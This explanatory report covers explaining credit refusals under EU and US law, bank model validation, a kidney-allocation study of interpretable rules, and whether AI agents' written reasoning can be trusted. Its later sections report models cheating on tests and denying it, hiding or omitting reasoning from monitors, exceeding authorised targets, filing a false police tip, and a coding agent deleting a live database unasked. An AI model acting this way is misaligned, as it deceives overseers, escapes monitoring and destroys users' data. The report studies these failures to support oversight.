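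Article 86 has its own weaknesses. The duty to explain falls on the deployer. When a bank buys a score from an agency, the deployer may be the bank, which does not know how the agency calculated the score. The right to an explanation also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those until December 2027, so a refused applicant may have trouble relying on it before then.

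The GDPR articles have not changed so far, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Both judgments remain good guides to the law until the EU adopts a final text.

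### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, to give the applicant a written statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons, as WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* explains. These requirements apply whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

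A lender cannot satisfy this duty by citing its internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). "You scored 50 and needed 60" would therefore not be enough on its own. The bank in the example might instead write "income too low" and "recent missed payment". The applicant would then know what to check, but not how much more income would have been enough.

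Even with a simple formula, it can be hard to identify the principal reasons for a refusal. If the bank counts the points that each input removed, debt repayments come first with 30 and the missed payment second with 20. Low income does not appear, because income only adds points. The bank could instead compare the applicant with a typical successful borrower who earns €2,600, repays €250 and has missed no payments. Then the applicant lost 30 points on income, 20 on the missed payment and only 5 on repayments. Both calculations are correct, yet debt repayments are the main reason in the first and the least important in the second. Lenders that use opaque models face the same choice, and outsiders are less likely to notice it.

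The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, said in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In practice, a lender that cannot find the reasons should not use the model. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), an entry in a consumer law library. The circular was one of 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew.

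In a second circular, issued in September 2023, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not simply choose from the checklist of reasons on its sample forms if none of them accurately describes the case. For example, a lender should not tick "insufficient income" as the closest available option when the refusal was based on something else. Lenders should check whether this circular is still in force before relying on it.

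The withdrawal does not remove the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars only explained how the CFPB interpreted them. Lenders no longer have an official statement that complexity is no defence, but no new rule allows that defence.

The American duty is probably more useful to an ordinary refused borrower in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make. Borrowers can get a much fuller explanation under the GDPR, but CK's case shows how long that can take when a company resists.

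### Checks inside the bank

A bank can give true and specific reasons for a bad decision. It may correctly tell an applicant that a missed payment lowered their score by 20 points, even if a single missed payment barely predicts whether people repay their loans. Someone else has to check the scoring rule itself, because applicants do not have the data to do it.

In 2011, American bank supervisors set out how to do this in a document known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have their models validated by people independent of those who built them, and to subject the models to "effective challenge". On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

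The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by experts who can get a model changed. They must understand the model, be independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the organisation to be heard. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer may understand the model but lacks the independence and standing. The AI Act requires similar competence and authority of a human overseer, but these experts examine the model as a whole instead of one refusal at a time, which is more realistic than spotting a wrong score in a queue of hundreds.

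Validation has three main parts. In the example, a validator would first examine the design and ask why one missed payment should cancel out €400 of monthly income. The validator would then compare the model's predictions with what borrowers actually did. After that, the bank keeps monitoring the model in case its customers or the economy change. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but the guidance allows exceptions for urgent business needs if the bank adds controls such as limits on use.

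Validation against real outcomes can miss wrongful refusals. A bank finds out when a borrower does not repay, but it does not usually find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. This is one reason applicants still need a way to contest refusals.

The guidance also covers models that banks buy. It accepts that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, but still advises banks to understand a model's design and performance and to monitor its results. A bank that did this would be better able to explain a score it bought than the banks in the SCHUFA case.

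However, these are recommendations, and the supervisors say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from them. They can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also say the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk management, which gives banks more freedom over who validates their models. The same reform rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

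A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its own governance. Other AI models remain within scope. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the supervisors plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, which could lead to further guidance.

Applying rules for statistical models to agents only after changing them is reasonable, because a validator can test a credit-scoring model on thousands of past applications, while an agent may look up different records or ask different questions each time. But the exclusion leaves banks with the least guidance on agents, which are also the least familiar systems. If a bank let an agent read applicants' bank statements and refuse loans, the bank would still owe each refused applicant specific reasons under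 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but it would have to work out for itself how to test whether the agent's reasons were true.

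## What interpretable rules cost in accuracy: a study of kidney allocation

A bank that must give true reasons for refusing a loan could use an interpretable model, but such models may make more mistakes than opaque ones. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in kidney allocation, where a mistake can waste a donated organ. Their system, which settles most cases with readable rules, was right 80.2% of the time on 21,574 kidneys from deceased donors, compared with 81.5% for an opaque model.

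### The decision

When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available in the United States, a matching system ranks the compatible patients on the waiting list. An organ procurement organisation then offers the kidney to the patients' hospitals in that order. The kidney deteriorates while the offers continue. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors were not transplanted, although many were probably usable.

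The organisation can place a kidney faster by going out of sequence, skipping patients higher on the list. This may save the kidney, but it is unfair to the patients who are skipped, and researchers have documented socioeconomic disparities in who receives such kidneys. The organisation should therefore go out of sequence only when the ordinary sequence is likely to fail.

Pollack and colleagues' models predict from the donor's records whether someone in the first 100 places on the list will accept the kidney. Acceptance within those places is a proxy for the kidney being easy to place. Patients in the first 100 places took about 90% of the kidneys that anyone eventually accepted. Of the kidneys still unplaced after that point, 58% were discarded, compared with 20% of all kidneys.

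The data cover 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to June 2025. The researchers used 70% of them to build the models, 15% to estimate how reliable each rule was, and the remaining 21,574 for the final test. Patients in the first 100 places had accepted 65.5% of the test kidneys.

One of the readable models is a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the donor to sort each kidney into exactly one group. The other is a set of 80 if-then rules, which an algorithm selected from a much larger collection of trees. Many of the rules use the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a standard score from 0% to 100% on which a lower number means a better kidney. They also use creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. The opaque model, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of so many trees that nobody can follow how it reached a particular prediction.

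### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that someone in the first 100 places accepts the kidney. If the organisation keeps a hard-to-place kidney on sequence, it risks losing the organ, and the study gives that mistake a cost of 1. If it moves an easy-to-place kidney out of sequence, it skips patients for nothing, at a cost of β. The expected costs are:

Keep on sequence: 1 − p

Place out of sequence: βp

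Keeping the kidney on sequence is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ βp. Adding p to both sides gives 1 ≤ p(1 + β), so the organisation should keep the kidney on sequence when p is at least

τ = 1/(1 + β)

The main results use β = 0.5, which treats the risk of losing a kidney as twice as bad as skipping patients needlessly. The threshold is then 1/1.5, or 2/3. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance has an expected penalty of 0.4 if offered in sequence and 0.3 if offered out of sequence, so it should leave the sequence even though someone near the top of the list would probably have taken it. At 80%, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.4, so the kidney should stay.

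Data cannot determine β, because it is a value judgement. Anyone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would set it to 1. That lowers the threshold to 1/2, so the kidney with a 60% chance would stay on sequence. Writing the formula down at least lets patients and regulators see this judgement and dispute it.

### When the system decides and when it defers

Each rule's estimate of p is uncertain, especially if few kidneys match the rule. The researchers therefore gave every rule a 99% confidence interval, using kidneys that had played no part in building it. If n of these kidneys match a rule and a share q of them found an early taker, the ends of the interval are

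(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z ≈ 2.58

For example, one rule matched 57 kidneys, and its interval of 0.071 to 0.317 corresponds to nine early acceptances. With ten times as many kidneys and the same share accepted early, the interval would shrink to about 0.12 to 0.20.

A readable model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. If a kidney matches several rules in the rule set, they must all support the same action. The system, called the Arbitrator, then combines the two models. It acts if both recommend the same action or if only one makes a recommendation. It defers if they conflict or if neither makes a recommendation.

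| Kidney | Decision tree | Rule set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index above 90.5%, extensive scarring | 0.032–0.067: move | 0.023–0.057: move | Out of sequence |
| Index 78.5–90.5%, little scarring, recovered by 2019 | 0.499–0.663: move | No rule applies | Out of sequence |
| Index 27.5–43.5%, high creatinine and sodium | 0.557–0.786: no recommendation | 0.788–0.882: keep | On sequence |
| Index up to 41.5%, some scarring, creatinine not very high | 0.486–0.710: no recommendation | No rule applies | Deferred |

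The interval from 0.499 to 0.663 ends just below the threshold of 0.667, so moving the kidney is the better choice throughout. The interval from 0.557 to 0.786 contains the threshold, so the better choice depends on the true value, and the tree makes no recommendation. The system still keeps that kidney on sequence because the rule set's prediction is certain enough. It defers the last kidney in the table because neither model can settle the case.

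In practice, a person would review the deferred kidneys. In the study, XGBoost decided them.

### What the readable rules cost

Readable rules decided 93.5% of the test cases. Compared with using XGBoost for every kidney, the system made roughly 300 more wrong decisions, and its average decision cost was 9.1% higher (0.143 versus 0.131).

| Cases | Share of kidneys | Arbitrator's accuracy | XGBoost's accuracy | Arbitrator's extra cost |
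|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readable models agree | 79.4% | 0.849 | 0.853 | 4.8% |
| Only the tree makes a recommendation | 7.8% | 0.565 | 0.658 | 28.0% |
| Only the rule set makes a recommendation | 6.4% | 0.606 | 0.653 | 20.0% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | XGBoost decides | 0.704 | None |
| All | 100% | 0.802 | 0.815 | 9.1% |

When the two readable models agree, their rules are almost as accurate as XGBoost. About two-thirds of the overall accuracy gap comes from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of the two made a recommendation.

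The tree relied on a 99% confidence interval but was right only 56.5% of the time, because the interval describes the average for a group, not the prospects of one kidney. If 58% of a group would find an early taker, a rule that treats them all alike has the lowest expected loss when it moves the whole group out of sequence, even though that decision is wrong for the 58%. XGBoost presumably does better because it can distinguish between kidneys within the group.

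In the test set, 2,738 kidneys with an index below 85% were discarded. The readable system would have flagged 1,920 of them for faster placement, 159 fewer than XGBoost's 2,079. Both systems would also have skipped many patients needlessly. The readable system would have flagged for faster placement about 2,400 of the 14,127 kidneys that someone near the top of the list had accepted.

The Arbitrator, the readable system, still does much better than a simple clinical score. A model that uses only the Kidney Donor Profile Index has an average decision cost of 0.180, and the Arbitrator achieves about three-quarters of XGBoost's improvement over that model.

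The system did not reliably defer the hardest cases. XGBoost was correct on about 70% of the deferred kidneys, but only about 65% of those that a single readable model had settled. A stricter version, which acts only when both models agree, has an average cost just 3.1% higher than XGBoost's, but it settles 79.4% of cases and leaves 4,453 kidneys for review instead of 1,393.

The stricter version seems the better choice for an organisation with enough reviewers, but the 3.1% depends on those reviewers deciding as well as XGBoost does. They would mostly review kidneys of middling quality, since the two models agree on 94.9% of kidneys with an index of 85% or more but on only 55.8% of those between 70% and 85%.

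### Auditing the rules

The readable models are less accurate, but experts can check their rules before anyone uses them. The 20,181 decisions that these models settled depend on 113 rules, few enough for a team of doctors to read them all. The researchers reached that number by merging neighbouring branches of the tree that led to the same action.

Even a reader without medical training can spot some odd rules. The rule with the interval from 0.499 to 0.663 covers only kidneys recovered by 2019, so it can never apply to a new donor. Two others depend on whether the donor's record lists California as the state. Pollack and colleagues point to a rule about donors shorter than 65 centimetres, where what matters medically may be that the donor was under two years old. XGBoost may have learned similar patterns, but it doesn't produce a list of rules that a reader could check for them.

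The researchers tried using an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6, instead of doctors, to audit the rules. The agent compared them with 20 medical papers and guidance documents that it had selected. It recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. If an organisation followed this advice, it could still automate 86.6% of the decisions that the readable models had settled. The audit would send 32.4% of the decisions that rested on one model back to a person, compared with 10.0% of those on which both agreed.

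All eight proposed reversals would keep a kidney on sequence when the learned rule would move it off sequence. Six concern donors with high creatinine. One of these rules covers kidneys with an index of at most 43.5% and creatinine above 3.765 milligrams per decilitre, unless the records give lack of oxygen as the cause of death. Its interval is 0.158 to 0.534, so hospitals have often refused such kidneys. Yet the agent cited recent studies suggesting that a short-term injury to a donor's kidneys need not shorten the life of the transplant, so the rule may reflect a habit that doctors should give up.

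Even so, reversing the rule could waste kidneys. The models predict whether hospitals will accept a kidney, while the cited studies concern how well it works after the transplant. One of the eight rules matched 57 kidneys, of which nine found an early taker. If the organisation kept such kidneys on sequence and hospitals went on refusing them, most would fail to find an early taker and could be discarded. Pollack and colleagues accept that the reversal makes sense only if the research holds up and doctors change their behaviour. Until then, it would be safer to show hospitals the evidence and leave the rule alone.

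The audit is weak evidence. The researchers told the agent to prioritise high-creatinine cases for reconsideration, so it is not surprising that six of the eight reversals concern those cases. They also encouraged the agent to be permissive about keeping and reversing rules. The agent set its own criteria and used a script to assess most of the rules in groups. No clinician checked the results.

### Limits of the study

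Pollack and colleagues measured accuracy against hospitals' past decisions, which may not have been right. To get a perfect score, a model would have to predict even the unjustified refusals. The outcome is also only a proxy for a wasted kidney, because about a fifth of the test kidneys that counted as hard to place were accepted after the hundredth place. For 23% of donors, the records show only one early acceptance and do not identify the kidney, so the researchers had to assign the outcome by a convention.

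The study also excluded 16,056 kidneys from donors with a record of out-of-sequence placement, to examine the ordinary sequence. But the excluded kidneys probably include many of the hard-to-place ones for which an organisation would want the system's help.

Hospitals' behaviour is changing too. Patients in the first 100 places accepted 71.8% of kidneys recovered in 2016–2019 but only 57.8% in 2023–2025. The researchers divided donors at random, so the test kidneys come from the same years as the training data, and the results do not show how well the rules would work on kidneys recovered in later years.

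Retraining the models would help, but Hatherley (2025) warns in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that users may not understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Readable rules have an advantage here because staff can compare the old rules with the new ones.

Nobody has used the Arbitrator to place a kidney. It recommends whether a kidney should leave the sequence but not where it should go, and a kidney that leaves the sequence may still go unused. The researchers estimate that it could have flagged about 3,700 of the 8,418 recovered kidneys that went unused in 2023, but the number of extra transplants would be smaller. The study also has no evidence on how staff would treat the recommendations, or on whether human reviewers would do better than XGBoost on the deferred cases.

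### Is the trade-off a myth?

Pollack and colleagues treat it as well known that interpretability requires giving up some accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. The claim applies mainly to tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a donor's age or an applicant's debts. Rudin argues that simple models often perform as well as complex ones on such data.

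One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules predicted it about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three past offences. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not prove that three rules can match the best machine learning.

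A credit-scoring competition is a better test. FICO supplied the data, and the organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a single decision tree predicts the outcome with about 72% accuracy, comparable to the best neural networks and boosted trees.

Understanding a model can also help people improve its data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Seeing what the models were doing helped the team find errors in the records and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more.

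Rudin explains why simple models often do well by starting from the set of all models nearly as accurate as the best one, for example within one percentage point. This is called the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that chance makes these sets of near-best models large. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on finding a job, which is not in the data. A complex model can fit such accidents in its training data and then do worse on new cases. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler type of model, and a larger share of the simpler models perform close to the best. A good readable model is therefore likely to exist, but is not guaranteed for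 any particular dataset.

Images and text are different because chance has much less effect on the right answer. As Rudin pointed out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance. A complex model can therefore keep improving where a simple one cannot, and neural networks dominate both fields. A rule about individual pixels would also mean little to a reader. Some image models instead compare parts of a photograph with examples, such as the head of a known sparrow, and Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they came from.

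Other studies of tabular data do find that interpretable models are less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and a readable one 0.900, where the score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper argues that users can keep the more accurate opaque model and add post hoc explanations with little loss of insight. Rudin objects that an explanation that matches a model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. That may be acceptable for studying general patterns, but not for telling an applicant why the bank refused a loan.

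The loss of accuracy also depends on which readable model one tries. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat standard readable models on nearly every dataset tested. It matched XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly behind on another. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For tasks with a yes-or-no answer, like the kidney prediction, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably indicate which would work, so an organisation has to try several before concluding that readable models are not good enough. Methods that search for especially compact models also took much longer to train.

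The kidney study tested few readable models. Its tree comes from CART, a method published in 1984 that chooses one question at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. Rudin objects to using CART to represent interpretable models. Apart from the rule set and the simple index scores, the only other readable model was a logistic regression, which used five facts about each donor, while XGBoost could use the full set. The gap of 1.3 percentage points therefore applies to these models, and a better readable model might reduce it.

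However, Rudin has in mind models that fit on an index card, and 80 rules plus a tree would not fit. Pollack and colleagues also tested a smaller version with seven rules. It still settled 89.2% of cases, and its average cost did not rise, partly because it passed more kidneys to XGBoost.

The evidence supports a weaker version of Rudin's position. A readable model may be less accurate than an opaque one even on tabular data, but the difference is often small enough that an organisation should measure it before choosing the opaque model. Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. That ban would not apply to XGBoost here, because it is 1.3 points more accurate than the interpretable model. Rudin also makes a milder proposal, which is to require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate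 interpretable ones are on the same task. Transplant officials could then decide whether flagging 159 more kidneys justifies using rules that nobody can check.

A company that uses a language model to answer customers or write software has no comparable set of readable rules to test and must often rely on the model's own explanation of its reasoning.

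## Whether an AI agent's written reasoning is a reliable record

Doctors could read all 113 rules behind the kidney study's decisions. An agent built on a language model has no such list of rules to read, because the model is a neural network. The model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the text so far through the same series of calculations for each token.

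A wholesaler, for example, might use an agent to check suppliers' invoices against delivery notes and pay those that match. If the agent pays £18,000 for a delivery that never came, the finance director will want to know why. There are three substitutes for a readable rule: the reasoning the agent wrote before it paid (its chain of thought), the explanation it gives if asked afterwards, and measurements of the model's internal activity.

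### What each would have to show

A chain of thought is good evidence of why an agent made a payment if the company saved the original text at the time, the payment depended on that text, and the text left out nothing important. An investigator can test whether the payment depended on the text by changing it. If the agent wrote that the delivery note matched the invoice, the investigator can change that sentence to say that the note is missing and let the model continue from there. If the model still pays, the original sentence probably did not lead to the payment. Omissions are harder to find because the investigator has to know from another source what is missing.

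Researchers found such omissions in much older models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described written reasoning as an incomplete representation of how a model reaches its answer. It cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2025), who put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

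Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. If the wholesaler's agent writes "delivery note not found, will assume it matches", the finance director knows what to check, even if the text omits other things. Researchers therefore distinguish faithful reasoning, which accurately describes how the model reached its answer, from monitorability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

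An explanation written afterwards is weaker evidence. The model generally has no record of its earlier calculations beyond the text of the session, so it constructs a plausible explanation from that text. The finance director could get a similar one by giving the same text to a different model. The apology a coding agent wrote after an outage at PocketOS, a software company, is one such explanation.

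An agent's written account may also be false. All five leading models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). AISI could know that these models had cheated only because it had evidence other than their answers.

Researchers can study a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. One method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the numbers inside the model whether, for example, it is producing a false statement. Another is to change some of those numbers and see whether the output changes, which gives better evidence of what causes the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues used the second method to study how an Anthropic model added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation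 estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

To use a probe as evidence, an investigator would need its error rates on cases where the truth is known. For example, a probe might flag 90% of false reports and wrongly flag 5% of true ones. If one report in 100 is false, among 10,000 reports the probe correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so about 15% of the flagged reports are false. The probe is more useful when other evidence already points to a problem. If the investigator already thought a report was as likely to be false as true, a flag would raise the probability that it was false to about 95%.

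The wholesaler probably can't do any of this itself, because providers of closed models give customers the text but not the internal numbers. The provider, which may also be the party the wholesaler wants to blame, would have to run the analysis using the same model version and inputs.

### Hard problems without visible working

Written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it to solve the problem. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, which makes the text part of the calculation. Korbak and colleagues call this need the "necessity to think out loud". On an easier problem, the model can reach the answer without writing anything, and any reasoning it does write may have little to do with the answer.

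AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working, and published the results on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a student about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty and do not show how often models leave their reasoning unwritten in ordinary work.

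Most business decisions are much easier than a 40-minute competition problem. A clerk can match an invoice to a delivery note in a minute or two, so even the earlier models may not have needed written reasoning to do it. Mathematics is an imperfect guide to office work, but the wholesaler should not assume that its agent had to write down its real reasons. The argument that an agent must write down its reasoning is stronger for long tasks, such as planning a month of deliveries around road closures and drivers' leave.

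AISI also instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how common such omissions are in real use. Still, this ability is improving quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated models' inability to control their reasoning as reassuring.

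The tests may not represent ordinary use. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from AISI, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind itself accepts that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. AISI says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so investigators have no ready substitute.

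### Why better models show less of their reasoning

The decline seems to come partly from the same changes that make models more capable. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), examined how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains.

Models reasoned better without writing when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, as measured by lower perplexity. Some changes to a model's architecture also helped it reason without writing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful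 for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and calls for every leading developer to publish its own figures. It also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" model, which repeats some of its layers before it produces a token. That would let it do more computation without writing anything.

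A company can still get a better record by paying for more computing power. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one reasoning briefly and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power overall. The wholesaler could use the smaller model with long reasoning for large invoices, and the larger model with brief reasoning, which is cheaper to run, for small ones.

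Training may help too. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker, Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for written reasoning that is informative about their output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning R reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output Y:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the decision before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If an agent pays half of all invoices and rejects the rest, H(Y) is one bit. Reasoning that always reveals the decision removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information, while wording that is the same for every invoice carries none.

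The training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. In models without that problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But informative reasoning can still be false. An agent that wrote "the delivery note matches" before every payment and "no match" before every rejection would score a full bit, even if it had never opened a delivery note.

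Customers may have trouble finding out how monitorable a model is. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report this information to the European Commission's AI Office, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). A wholesaler does not receive those reports, so it should ask the provider for the same information before it buys an agent.

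### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

An agent can also mislead its user by omitting what went wrong. The wholesaler's agent might report "all March invoices checked" even though it could not open one of the delivery notes.

A simple precaution is to tell the agent to list every file it could not open and every check it skipped. The list may be incomplete, so the wholesaler should also compare it with the error messages in the log. Ordinary software can do this without the agent.

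A company still needs records even as its agents become better behaved. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, in one of the company's tests GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a good reason to prefer the newer model, but a finance director investigating an agent's failure can't explain one payment from an average over many tests.

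### Logs of actions and inputs

The wholesaler's most reliable evidence is a log of the agent's actions and inputs, if the software around the agent writes the log and the agent cannot change it. It might show that the agent requested a delivery note at 10:41, received the message "file not found", and paid the invoice at 10:42. This record does not depend on the model's description of events, and the finance director can check the payment against the bank's records.

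| Question for the inquiry | Firmest evidence | What the agent's own words can add |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Its logged actions, checked against the bank's records | Little, unless the log has gaps |
| What information did it have? | The saved inputs, including error messages | A pointer to the input that mattered |
| What could it do, and what had the company told it to do? | The permissions and instructions in force that day | Signs that it misread an instruction |
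| Why did it pay? | Reruns with one input changed | An explanation to test in the reruns |

The wholesaler can also use the log to rerun the case. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a single rerun is weak evidence. The wholesaler could run the case 20 times with the delivery note missing and 20 times with a note recording that nothing arrived. If the agent pays 18 times when the note is missing and never when the note is there, it reads the notes it can find but tends to pay without one. The wholesaler then knows what to fix without relying on the agent's written reasoning.

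As with a refused loan, a rerun needs the original inputs and model version. The AI Act's logging duties do not clearly require saving them in full. The wholesaler also needs the provider to keep the old version available.

### The case for keeping written reasoning

The wholesaler should save the agent's written reasoning as well, because it can reveal things that a list of actions does not. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how often a monitor noticed an agent doing an unauthorised side task. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the detection rate by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the monitor caught that model very often even without its reasoning, or because METR had only summaries of that reasoning.

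The newer results also give some support for continuing to monitor agents' reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models evade monitors that see only their actions more often than earlier models did, whereas the reasoning of OpenAI's agents stayed transparent even when the agents tried to alter their own records. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

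Investigators should give more weight to an agent's written reasoning when it reveals an error than when it says everything was in order. If an agent writes "Delivery note missing, pay anyway", that suggests a specific fault, which investigators can confirm in the log. A statement such as "All documents match" proves very little, since the agent could have written it without checking.

An agent's written reasoning may sometimes be the only evidence from the time about why it acted. In *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report based partly on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) count investigating incidents as part of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use. Serious incidents have already occurred. O'Keefe and Winter, who argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, mention Anthropic agents that submitted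 a false tip to a real police department. An investigator could use a log to establish what such an agent sent and when, but would want to read what it wrote beforehand to find out whether it had mistaken a test scenario for a real crime.

Saved reasoning may repeat personal data from the documents the agent read, so the company has to limit who can see it and for how long. The provider may also give the company only a summary, which could omit something important from the original. The company's contract should therefore require the provider to keep the original reasoning for a fixed period and hand it over after an incident.

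## Outages blamed on coding agents: PocketOS and Amazon

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Four months earlier, according to press reports, Amazon's own coding agent had deleted and rebuilt part of a running service. Both agents had permissions that nobody had meant to give them, and the companies involved disagreed about whether the AI or the people were at fault.

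### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud host.

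1. The agent came across a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match what the system expected.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk that holds an application's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
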